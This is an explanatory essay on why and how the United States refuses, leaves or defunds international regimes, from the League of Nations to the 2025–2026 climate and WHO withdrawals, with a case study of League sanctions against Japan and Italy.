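# American exits from international regimes and their lessons for AI governance

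## What counts as an American exit, and how does one happen?

The United States has often helped design international institutions and then stayed out of them or left. President Woodrow Wilson chaired the commission that drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate kept the country out. American diplomats negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, but no president ever asked the Senate to approve it. The country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change twice and left it twice. In January 2026 it left the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health. Each time, the remaining governments had to decide whether to carry on and who would pay. Governments trying to write international rules for artificial intelligence may face the same decisions, because most of the leading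 AI companies are American.

In international relations, a regime is a set of agreed rules for how states behave on one issue. Some regimes have an organisation to run them, such as the WHO in global health, which has its own staff and budget. Much of the climate regime, by contrast, consists of three linked treaties and a yearly conference. A hegemon is the most powerful state in a system, and since 1945 that has been the United States. A hegemon tends to supply a large part of a regime's money and diplomacy, so its departure tests the regime more than an ordinary member's would.

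Exit means any ending or refusal of American support. Refusal means declining to join or ratify an agreement that the United States helped to negotiate, as with the Kyoto Protocol. Withdrawal means formally ending membership. For example, the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and its membership ends on 31 December 2026 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, 2026).

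Defunding means remaining a member but no longer paying. In August 2025 the administration cut $521 million from the State Department's contributions to international organisations, according to IDDRI, a French think tank on sustainable development. The Pan American Health Organization lost money, although the United States did not leave it. The legal effect of a cut depends on the kind of contribution. Assessed contributions are membership dues set by a formula, and a member that stops paying them runs up a debt. Voluntary contributions are given by choice, usually for a stated purpose, and a donor can normally stop them without breaking any rule.

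One form of exit can lead to another. The August 2025 cuts also affected the Colombo Plan Council, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History. Five months later, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from all three.

### Ways in and ways out

International law and American constitutional law both apply when the United States leaves an agreement. Under international law, the head of state need only send other governments a written notice that follows the agreement's exit clause. Constitutional law determines who in Washington may decide to send that notice, which depends on how the country joined. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) describes the routes for withdrawal.

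In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president has ratified after two-thirds of the senators present approved it. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris, by voice vote without opposition.

Most international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without the Senate's two-thirds consent. Some rest on the president's own constitutional powers, others on an earlier treaty. The Obama administration treated the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement. Congress worried that presidents were using these agreements to bypass the Senate, sometimes secretly, and in 1972 it passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every such agreement (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements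 and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026).

The remaining way to make a binding agreement is through an act of Congress, with ordinary majorities in both houses authorising the agreement in advance or approving it afterwards. The United States joined the WHO under a 1948 joint resolution, in which Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if the country had paid its dues for the current year. That condition later contributed to a dispute over unpaid dues. Presidents also make political commitments, which are not legally binding, so a government can drop one at any time and face only diplomatic consequences. The Obama administration classified the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment.

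The simplest agreements to leave are executive agreements that the president could make without Congress, because hardly anyone disputes that the president can also end them without Congress. When an agreement rests on a statute, Congress can write the terms of exit into that statute or order an exit itself. In 1986 it overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto and ordered the administration to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and Reagan complied. Presidents have also ended agreements of this kind on their own, mostly without objection. Scholars disagree about whether presidents can do the same with agreements that Congress approved after the president had concluded them, chiefly trade deals, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce.

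The rules for leaving are unsettled for treaties that the Senate has approved. The Constitution has a procedure for making these treaties but none for ending them, so the method has been set by practice, which has changed over time. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces that practice from 1798, when Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. Through the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually acted together. In 1899, William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress, and during the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to act alone.

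In Goldwater v. Carter (1979), the Supreme Court left open whether a president can end a treaty alone. President Jimmy Carter had moved to end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial judge held that the Senate had to take part, but the appeals court reversed. The Supreme Court then ordered the lower courts to dismiss the suit, without hearing argument or agreeing on a reason, which left Carter's decision in place. According to Oxford University Press' *Goldwater v. Carter*, four justices considered the matter a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought that courts could decide it, but that this suit had come too early. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), Powell also observed that no provision explicitly gives the president the power to terminate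 treaties. In 2002 a federal court dismissed a similar suit over President George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Defenders of presidential power compare leaving a treaty to dismissing an official. The Senate must confirm many senior officers, but the president can remove many of them alone. Opponents point to the clause that makes treaties, like statutes, part of the "supreme Law of the Land". They argue that since repealing a statute requires going back through the legislative process, canceling a treaty should require at least the Senate's approval. Defenders reply that the clause only places treaties and statutes above state law, and that the two differ in other ways, since the president, not Congress, takes the last step in binding the country to a treaty. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International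 Agreements* that the president has no general power to end agreements alone. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would require the same degree of approval as joining it. No court has adopted this rule, and more than a century of practice contradicts it.

The mainstream view is between these positions. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary that American legal scholars published in 2018, says a president may unilaterally withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's original resolution nor a later statute has restricted it. The second condition is disputed. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which permits surveillance flights over members' territory. Trump gave notice in 2020 without the warning,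 and the Justice Department issued an opinion that Congress may not restrict the president's choice at all. Congress responded in 2023 with a law forbidding any president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, the first statute of its kind.

A court might be more willing to hear a case under that law than the justices were in 1979. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that judges can resolve a conflict between a statute and a president's claimed constitutional powers. But anyone who sued would have to show a personal injury, which members of Congress have often failed to do.

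None of this hindered the recent climate exits. Congress had placed no limit on leaving the climate convention, and Nevitt and Patel conclude in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) that the withdrawal is likely to stand. In practice, a president can usually withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, even though joining one requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

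### Notice periods

That signature rarely has immediate effect, because treaties usually require a notice period between the announcement of a withdrawal and the withdrawal itself. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that most international organisations set this period at six months to a year, and NATO's is a year. If a treaty has no exit clause but its parties meant to allow withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sets a default of twelve months.

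A party to the Paris Agreement must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and then another year before it is out. The agreement took effect in November 2016, so the exit Trump announced in June 2017 could not be completed until November 2020. The second exit required only the one-year wait, because the three years had already passed by 2025. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notice to the other parties, gives 27 January 2025 as the date of notification and 27 January 2026 as the date of exit.

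Notice periods give the remaining members time to bargain, and sometimes give voters time to change the president. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for mail between countries. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and Trump cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. President Joe Biden revoked the first American notice to leave the WHO, given in 2020, when he took office. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw. An announcement is therefore weak evidence of an exit, and it is safer to count from the date membership legally ends.

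That date can also make the exit look later than it was in practice. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* points out that the United States skipped key climate meetings and failed to file its compulsory emissions report in 2025, while it was still a party to the convention.

The table gives the five main cases. The dates for the first Paris exit and the return come from a UN briefing that the newspaper 21st Century Chronicle reported. The dates for the climate convention come from the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Ahmad (2025), in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*, reported that the WHO had received the American letter. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called the country "instrumental in creating" both climate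 agreements.

| Case | American role in the design | Form and date of exit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Wilson chaired the drafting of the Covenant | Refusal: the Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and March 1920 | Never joined |
| Kyoto Protocol | Negotiated it in 1997 and signed it in 1998 | Refusal: no president sent it to the Senate; Bush rejected it in March 2001 | Never joined |
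| Paris Agreement, first exit | Instrumental in creating it | Withdrawal: announced June 2017, effective 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second climate exit | Instrumental in creating both the Paris Agreement and the 1992 convention | Withdrawal: from Paris, effective 27 January 2026; from the convention, notified 27 February 2026, effective 27 February 2027 | None so far |
| World Health Organization | Helped to draft its constitution in 1946 | Withdrawal: notified January 2025, effective January 2026 | None so far |

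Researchers who count exits use a narrower definition. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, writing for the political-science site Good Authority, count only departures from formal intergovernmental organisations, which have at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Their figures therefore exclude America's refusals to join the League and Kyoto, and both exits from Paris.

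### The memorandum of January 2026

The same distinction changes how the largest single announcement of exits in American history looks. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to and every treaty it was party to. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing all departments to withdraw from 66 bodies "as soon as possible". *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The list is oddly mixed, with the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, alongside the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories.

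The memorandum did not itself end any membership that required formal notice of withdrawal. Linzer and Bhatia, in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* (2026), warned at the time that the announcement might remain symbolic until the government took the procedural steps. For the UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal loosely, as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them as far as the law allows, which is closer to defunding. The United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the climate convention seven weeks after the memorandum, and it remains a party until the notice takes effect.

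The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them among the 66 bodies on the list. They name the tropical timber body, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the Colombo Plan Council, and a centre in Rome for the preservation of cultural property. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some of the UN entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. Four other UN entries are regional commissions of a single UN council.

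In their Good Authority article, the same scholars count six formal organisations, which may be a little low. The list also includes the International Renewable Energy Agency, the Commission for Environmental Cooperation and the Pacific Regional Environment Programme, each with a founding agreement, a secretariat and at least three member states. Adding these to the four named bodies makes at least seven. Even ten would be only a ninth of American memberships. In an interview for *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations* (Clary, 2026), the political scientist Brian Greenhill was somewhat reassured that the list omitted the UN itself, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, NATO and the OECD, the club of developed economies.

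Six is a lot by the country's own historical standards. The United States had previously withdrawn from 18 formal organisations, and never from more than two in a year. The list was also not final, because Trump kept the review open. In September 2026 the administration gave notice to leave the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that was not among the 66. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported that the administration was weighing further steps.

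The withdrawals look smaller still when measured in money. IDDRI estimates that those announced between January 2025 and January 2026 represent about 4% of what the United States contributed to international organisations in 2023. An individual organisation can lose a far larger share of its own budget. The United States supplied 20% of the WHO's budget in 2022 and 2023. The 4% also excludes money withheld from bodies to which the United States still belongs. Total American contributions have dropped steeply since 2023, and IDDRI expects that they could be four times smaller in 2026 than in 2024. If so, the United States will have taken far more money out of international organisations by defunding them than by leaving.

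## Why does the United States leave regimes it helped to build?

A government that announces it is leaving an international organisation often wants to change the organisation, and sometimes hopes to stay. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) describes leaving as "costly negotiation for institutional change". States compromise on the rules when they found an organisation. As power and preferences shift, the rules come to suit some members badly. Those members first try votes, money and diplomacy. If that fails, they can threaten to leave, which makes the other members consider carrying on without them.

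On this account, a member whose preferences have drifted away from those of the other members is more likely to leave, because it is less satisfied and less able to win arguments inside. A state that is losing power relative to others is also more likely to leave, because it has reason to use its leverage before it weakens further, whereas a rising state can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find both patterns in a dataset of 387 withdrawals by all countries between 1914 and 2022. They find no systematic link with populist or nationalist governments, most of which stay in the organisations they criticise. They also find that states do not leave organisations with strong enforcement powers more often than those with weak ones. These findings are averages over a century and nearly 200 countries, so populism could still matter a great deal in one country.

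The postal dispute of 2018 fits the bargaining account best. Washington objected to its costs in the Universal Postal Union, especially compared with China's, and in October 2018, after failing to secure reforms from inside, it announced that it would leave. *US push will deliver speedier global postal reform* (2018), a business briefing published the next month, warned that this brinkmanship could backfire by alienating friends and foes. But the other members gave way at an extraordinary congress of the union in September 2019. According to Steidler, of the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, Trump chose the trade adviser Peter Navarro to lead the American delegation there. *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that backed the tactic, credits the result to a threat tied to specific demands. It concedes that funding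 cuts with no policy goal weaken American influence.

NATO is a less clear case. In 2018 Trump called the alliance obsolete, said its costs were unfair and threatened to leave. Other members then moved faster on a 2014 pledge to spend 2% of GDP on defence, and the United States stayed. But the pledge predated the threat, and Russia's seizure of Crimea had given European governments their own reason to rearm, so it is hard to say how much the threat sped them up.

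In both disputes the threat worked without an exit, and governments rarely carry out such threats, as one would expect if they are bargaining moves. The theory therefore explains threats better than departures, because a completed withdrawal means either that the negotiation failed or that nobody meant to reach an agreement.

### Control over decisions

Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) argues in *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* that the less influence the United States has in an institution it dislikes, the harder it attacks. He counts more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States ended its support for an institution, a broader measure than exits because it includes refusals and defunding.

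The United States has the largest voting share at the World Bank and an outsized role in choosing its president. Trump criticised the bank in his first term. He stopped after it created a fund for women entrepreneurs that Ivanka Trump had championed and later chose his candidate, David Malpass, as its president.

Washington has less control over the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it can block decisions there. Appointing judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, requires consensus among the members. The Obama administration blocked individual judges, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all of them. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. The United States could then raise tariffs without risking a final ruling against it, so it had no need to leave. President Biden continued to block appointments.

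The UN Human Rights Council decides by majority, so the United States could not control it or block its resolutions condemning Israel. Trump withdrew the country from the council in 2018.

Benjamin Daßler developed the theory with Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck in *How negative institutional power moderates contestation* (2024). Their version also considers how well a state can escape unwanted decisions by leaving. The two kinds of power together determine whether a dissatisfied state complains, obstructs from within, leaves, or tries to undo the institution. The study's twelve cases, four of them from Trump's first term, are enough to make the theory plausible but too few to show how often it fails.

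The theory also suggests why a founder might turn against an institution it created. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024) uses the trade regime to illustrate how bringing in more states extends an institution's reach but reduces the hegemon's control. The United States can end up regularly losing votes in an organisation it designed for a few dozen allies.

In January 2025 the same three scholars published predictions for Trump's second term in *Decoding “America First”* (2025), a post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva. They expected the United States to stay in the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), NATO and the WTO. They thought it might well abandon the climate convention, the Human Rights Council, the UN Population Fund and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. US membership in the first group looked less secure then than it does now. Malloch-Brown,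 a former UN deputy secretary-general, wrote that visitors to the spring 2025 meetings of the bank and the fund wondered whether the two institutions were "next in President Trump's firing line". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reassured them that America First meant expanding American leadership in both.

The predictions have held up well, though most were easy. In his first term Trump had already left the council and stopped paying the two agencies, so the climate convention was the only new one of the four. The post's reason for including it was also mistaken. It listed the convention among bodies that decide by majority, but the parties have never agreed on a voting rule and decide by consensus. The United States left even though it had much the same power to obstruct there as it has in the WTO.

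Influence also depends on more than voting rules. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization was close to adopting the first binding emission targets for shipping, and the United States had no veto. According to *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick, 2026), Trump threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, higher port fees and sanctions on their officials. Several countries that had voted for the plan, including Jamaica and the Bahamas, then abstained or voted to postpone it. If threats like these count as influence, the United States has some almost everywhere, and the theory needs a way to identify in advance where it has too little.

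### Politics at home

The American Constitution makes joining a treaty unusually difficult because it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Even if all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. This helps to explain the refusals. The Senate voted down the League's treaty in 1919 and 1920, and in its unanimous Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997 it warned President Bill Clinton that it would not accept a treaty like Kyoto. The two-thirds rule cannot directly explain withdrawals, because presidents usually make those alone, but it does make them easier. A president who cannot find 67 votes is likely to use an executive agreement, as Obama did for Paris, and the next president can withdraw from it by sending a letter.

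Party predicts past exits less well than one might expect. In *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) count 13 American withdrawals from formal organisations between 1945 and 2022, fewer than the 18 in their later tally. Democratic administrations announced seven of the 13 and Republican administrations six. The Clinton administration left the UN's industrial development body, for example, and the Obama administration left the International Rubber Study Group. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement but stayed out of the Iran nuclear deal and the Treaty on Open Skies.

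Voters, however, divide by party. The same study reports four survey experiments from Trump's first term. In one part, the researchers told a nationally representative sample that international organisations are useful but sometimes fall short, and asked whether the United States should stay in the imperfect ones. A quarter said it should definitely remain and 40% said it probably should, while 26% said it should probably withdraw and 9% said it definitely should. Respondents then chose between pairs of invented candidates for the 2028 presidential election, whose policies and personal traits varied at random. Candidates who favoured leaving gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats.

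Two further experiments tested how politicians justify an exit. Support rose when the text presented leaving as good for the national interest, mainly because independents changed their minds. Politicians already argue this way. Of the justifications given for American withdrawals and threats to withdraw since 1919, 44% concerned the cost of cooperation and 41% security or sovereignty. The experiments show that a Republican candidate can win votes by promising to leave, but not that any president left for that reason, and the paper does not argue that policymakers follow public opinion on these questions.

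International organisations are also convenient to blame, because few voters know what they do. In an interview with Louis in *Multilateralism without the United States*, Heinkelmann-Wild gives the Population Fund as an example. The first Trump administration falsely accused the Fund of supporting forced abortion in China, which let the administration attack abortion, China and UN officials at once. He also describes pressures that will outlast Trump: growing polarisation over foreign policy, more intrusive institutions and the rise of China. The United States can also act on its frustration more freely than weaker states, which have to band together to have any effect, because a hegemon has other ways to get what it wants. This fits the finding about declining powers, since a country can lose ground for decades and still be the strongest.

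### The government's case

The administration argues that American taxpayers pay more than anyone else into the UN system, yet the United States has one vote among nearly 200 in most of its bodies. It also says that governments give these organisations new tasks and seldom end old ones, because every programme acquires defenders. In its view, the staff develop aims of their own, and some of the results directly contradict policies that Americans have voted for. The 2025 National Security Strategy accuses parts of the system of "outright anti-Americanism" and of seeking to dissolve national sovereignty.

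On this view, financial pressure brings about far more reform than polite requests do. Congress made payment of UN dues conditional on budget discipline in 1985 and 1999, and both times the negotiated outcome was close to what Washington wanted. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, says the aim now is a UN that "does less and does it better". The current pressure has also had results. Waltz points to a 15% cut in the UN's regular budget and the loss of nearly 3,000 headquarters posts, which together reduce the American bill by about $126 million a year.

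Romero and Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that favours international cooperation, agree that the UN has sprawled, that its members rarely review old mandates, and that perhaps only an administration willing to provoke a confrontation could have forced serious talks about reform. But they reject the argument about sovereignty. They reply that joining a treaty under the Constitution is itself a use of sovereignty, and that the United States usually attaches reservations that protect its freedom to act. It gives up some room for manoeuvre in return for similar promises from other countries.

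The complaints about waste and dues are the strongest part of the case for leaving, though they are a better argument for hard bargaining. A member can withhold money and say what would make it pay again, but it loses its vote on the budget if it leaves. The exits also saved little money.

### Do the exits since 2025 still look like bargaining?

In *Five Questions on America’s Withdrawal from International Organizations*, Cottiero (2026) argues that the current American retreat differs from earlier exits. When the United States left UNESCO in 1984, it wanted reforms there and signalled that it remained committed to the wider system. Cottiero sees the current retreat as ideologically consistent, because it starts from hostility to international organisations in general. The administration has also closed whole State Department offices and cut staff it would need if it meant to negotiate its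 way back in.

The Trump administration's record is mixed. Romero and Patrick sort its conduct into four kinds: leaving, coercing from inside, building substitutes, and staying on condition of reform. It is plainly negotiating over the UN budget. By spring 2026 the United States owed about $4 billion, and internal memos listed nine reforms it wanted before paying. They included an overhaul of UN pensions, an end to business-class travel for most officials, and a block on Chinese money for a fund that the secretary-general controls. The World Bank has again won favour through concessions, dropping its ban on financing nuclear power but keeping its target for climate lending. All NATO members except Spain have agreed to aim for spending 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, although Trump's doubts about defending allies have made the alliance less credible.

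The 66 exits show much less sign of negotiation. The memorandum of January 2026 named no reform that would have kept the United States in any of the bodies, whereas the postal union had known exactly what Washington wanted. The administration had also sent nobody to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil or the G20 summit in South Africa, where it could have sought better terms. The most important bodies on the list work on climate, gender and development, where the administration objects to the purpose of the work as well as its cost.

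Part of the bargaining account still holds. The United States has become an outlier, as the theory predicts for a country about to leave. In March 2026 it forced a vote on a UN text on women's rights that members normally adopt by consensus, and lost by 37 votes to one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas themselves describe the January list as an "a-la-carte approach", with Washington dropping smaller bodies in which it has less influence and whose aims it does not share. Their explanation is close to Heinkelmann-Wild's argument but adds ideology.

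The Duck of Minerva post suggests that other governments offer the United States vetoes or senior posts to keep it in, although this would make decisions slower and less fair. Such an offer might work where the United States has stated its conditions, as it has over UN dues. It is unlikely to bring the United States back to the climate convention, because consensus already let it obstruct decisions there and the administration rejects the treaty's purpose.

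## Did the League of Nations fail because the United States stayed out?

The founders of the League of Nations offered the United States nearly everything that might persuade a reluctant great power to join. The Covenant gave it a permanent seat on the Council, where the strongest members would deal with disputes. Washington could have vetoed most decisions, because they needed the agreement of every member present. The American president was also to summon the first meetings. The Senate still rejected membership, and the League began work in January 1920 without the United States. It failed to prevent a second world war, which began less than twenty years later.

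The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the Senate's decision as the fifth worst in the history of American foreign policy. But the League had weaknesses besides the American absence, and American choices mattered far more in some of its crises than in others.

### What the members promised

Article 10 of the Covenant committed members to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression, and the Council would "advise upon" how to do it. Article 12 required members to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or a Council inquiry, and to wait three months after the result before going to war.

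Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of these rules, the others had to treat this as an act of war against themselves and immediately cut off trade and finance with the offender. They also had to stop the offender's dealings with everyone else, including the citizens of countries outside the League. The Council could only recommend what military force each government should contribute. The Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations* shows how much the system relied on the economic penalty, and therefore on who controlled the world's trade. Because the United States was outside the League, members applying Article 16 in full might have had to stop American ships.

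### The Senate's three votes

Senators feared that Article 10 of the League's Covenant, which was part of the Treaty of Versailles, would oblige the United States to fight in foreign wars without a decision by Congress. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who led the opposition to President Wilson's terms, proposed ratifying the treaty with 14 reservations. One of them, recorded in Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*, would have let Congress take the country out of the League by a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. The United States alone would have judged whether it had met its obligations before leaving.

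The reservation on Article 10 went further. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261* records that the Senate approved a version of it by 54 votes to 26 in March 1920. Under that version, the United States accepted no obligation to defend any other country, whether by armed force or by "any form of economic discrimination", which included sanctions.

Only sixteen senators, known as the irreconcilables, opposed the League on any terms, according to Macmillan. Most Democrats supported the treaty, and Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty* describes them urging Wilson to accept Lodge's reservations. Wilson, partly paralysed by a stroke, replied that the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty" and told Democrats to vote against them.

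The Senate voted on the Treaty of Versailles twice on 19 November 1919. Wilson's Democrats and the irreconcilables defeated the version with reservations by 55 votes to 39, and Lodge's Republicans then joined the irreconcilables to defeat the original treaty by 53 to 38. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center gives both counts. On 19 March 1920, enough Democrats defied Wilson to produce a majority of 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, but this was seven votes short of the required two-thirds, according to the educational website findingDulcinea.

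If Wilson had been less stubborn and accepted Lodge's reservations, the Senate would probably have approved the treaty. But the historian Adam Tooze argues that other members, particularly Britain and Japan, would have found the reservations very hard to accept, according to Thompson's review of recent books on the period, *American Power and Interwar Internationalism* (2018).

The Senate's resistance outlasted both men. In January 1935 senators voted 52 to 36 to join the World Court, the League's judicial body, again falling seven votes short of the required two-thirds majority.

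### Manchuria

The American refusal to join did not lead many other states to refuse. The League kept growing until 1934, and in its early years the threat of sanctions worked against small states. In 1921 it helped persuade Yugoslavia to abandon an invasion of Albania, and in 1925 it restrained Greece in a conflict with Bulgaria, according to Maiolo and Robson's *The League of Nations* (2025).

Japan was a much harder case. It was a permanent member of the Council with one of the world's largest navies, and in September 1931 its army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The American government partly cooperated with the League. In October the Council invited it to join the discussions, and Prentiss Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, attended with instructions to speak only about the Kellogg–Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty in which the United States and other countries renounced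 war. An American general, Frank McCoy, served on the League's commission of inquiry. In January 1932 Secretary of State Henry Stimson announced that the United States would not recognise territorial changes made in violation of the pact, and the League adopted much the same policy. But President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions.

In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan over Manchuria. Japan alone voted against it and gave notice the next month that it would leave. The League never applied Article 16, which provided for sanctions. An embargo would have needed the United States, Japan's largest export market, but League members showed little interest in one themselves. The United States went about as far diplomatically as they did, so its refusal to join the League in 1920 explains only a small part of this failure.

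### Why an oil embargo on Italy depended on Washington

Ethiopia is much better evidence for the argument that the League needed the United States. Italy, also a permanent Council member, invaded the country in October 1935. The Council quickly found that Italy had violated Article 12, and 50 of the 54 members present in the Assembly endorsed the finding, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. From 18 November, members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods and stopped selling Italy certain war materials.

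The embargo list covered goods the world bought mainly from League members. It left out coal, iron, steel and, most importantly, oil. The Italians fought with aircraft, tanks and lorries against Ethiopians who moved on foot, and Italy produced only about 7% of the crude oil it used in 1935. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said a wider embargo on minerals would have forced a retreat from Ethiopia "within a week".

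League members discussed adding oil to the sanctions on Italy in November 1935 but postponed a decision. In February 1936 a committee of experts assessed the likely effects of an oil embargo. *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, a cable to Washington, summarizes the main findings. Italy had used an estimated 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935 and had enough in stock or on the way for three to three and a half months. The experts asked who outside the League could supply Italy after that.

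The United States provided only 6.6% of Italy's petrol imports in 1934, when Italy was still at peace, according to a London newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. But it was the world's largest oil producer and could easily replace what League members withheld. British government figures in Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia* show that American companies had already begun to sell Italy far more.

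| American oil exports (barrels) | To Italy, 1934 | To Italy, 1935 | To Italian Africa, 1935 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 | 15,143 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 | 48 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 | 25,777 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 | 111,246 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 | 69,429 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 | 221,643 |

Exports to Italy in these five months were seven times as high as a year earlier. Italian Africa, where the invasion was based, had taken 44 barrels in the same months of 1934. At seven or eight barrels to the ton, the December shipments alone would have met two-fifths to half of Italy's average monthly consumption.

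The experts also considered a ban on transport. Italy's own tankers could carry about half of what it needed, and it could hire ships from non-members for the rest at greater cost. The experts pointed especially to the American and German fleets.

They concluded that an embargo by League members would be effective if the United States limited its exports to Italy to the normal level before 1935. Otherwise, the embargo would only make Italian purchases "more difficult and expensive". The United States was indispensable here because it could sell Italy oil if others stopped, even though it sold Italy very little in ordinary years.

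Washington gave the League no such assurance. The State Department asked companies to hold back but had no power to compel them. In the same month as the experts' report, Congress extended the Neutrality Act, which banned arms sales to countries at war, but did not add oil to the ban. The Manchester Guardian, quoted in Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*, thought the League should go first, because a League embargo would greatly strengthen Americans who did not want their country to supply an unjust war. But League governments preferred to know what the Americans would do before acting.

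On 2 March the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them. German troops entered the Rhineland five days later, giving the two governments a more pressing danger to think about. Italian forces took the Ethiopian capital in May, and the League ended its sanctions in July.

Economic historians still disagree about what an embargo could have achieved. Ristuccia's working paper, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, estimated Italian demand for fuel and concluded that a League embargo on crude oil would have failed without active American help. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), is more optimistic. It finds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included fuel oil and the heavy residues that Italian refineries processed. Such an embargo could have succeeded with limited American cooperation,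 provided that the United States kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels, which was close to the condition the experts had set in 1936.

Even a successful oil embargo might have come too late for Ethiopia. Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil in stock in December 1935 and was using no more than 30,000 a month at the front. If the army had first claim on the stock, it had enough for almost two years. Sanctions would have had to work by damaging Italy's domestic economy, and the war was over in seven months.

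### The work that outlived the political League

Most of the League's staff worked on matters other than war. Its largest section, the Economic and Financial Organisation, had 56 employees when the Disarmament Section had nine permanent and four temporary staff. The economists collected statistics on trade and banking, organised international conferences and arranged loans to rescue the finances of Austria, Hungary and other countries. The Health Organisation developed international standards for biological medicines, and Borowy (2011), in *International health work*, credits it with profoundly influencing how the world thinks about health. Other bodies monitored the drug trade.

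Americans took part in much of this. Huntington Gilchrist, for example, became assistant director of the section that supervised the mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that the victors governed under League oversight. Maiolo and Robson report that Wall Street banks supplied 42% of the money for the League's rescue loans. Counting public and private money, Americans gave more to the League in its first eight years than any country except Britain. The Rockefeller Foundation was a major donor.

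Susan Pedersen's essay *Back to the League of Nations* (2007) helped draw historians' attention to this work. Pedersen argues that these bodies could not coerce states but spread international norms, some of them lasting, and trained a generation of international officials. In *Securing the World Economy* (2013), a history of the Economic and Financial Organisation, Patricia Clavin argues that the League's many activities often left it ineffective in a crisis. But she also argues that they kept information moving between governments and connected fields, such as finance and security, that separate organisations might have kept apart.

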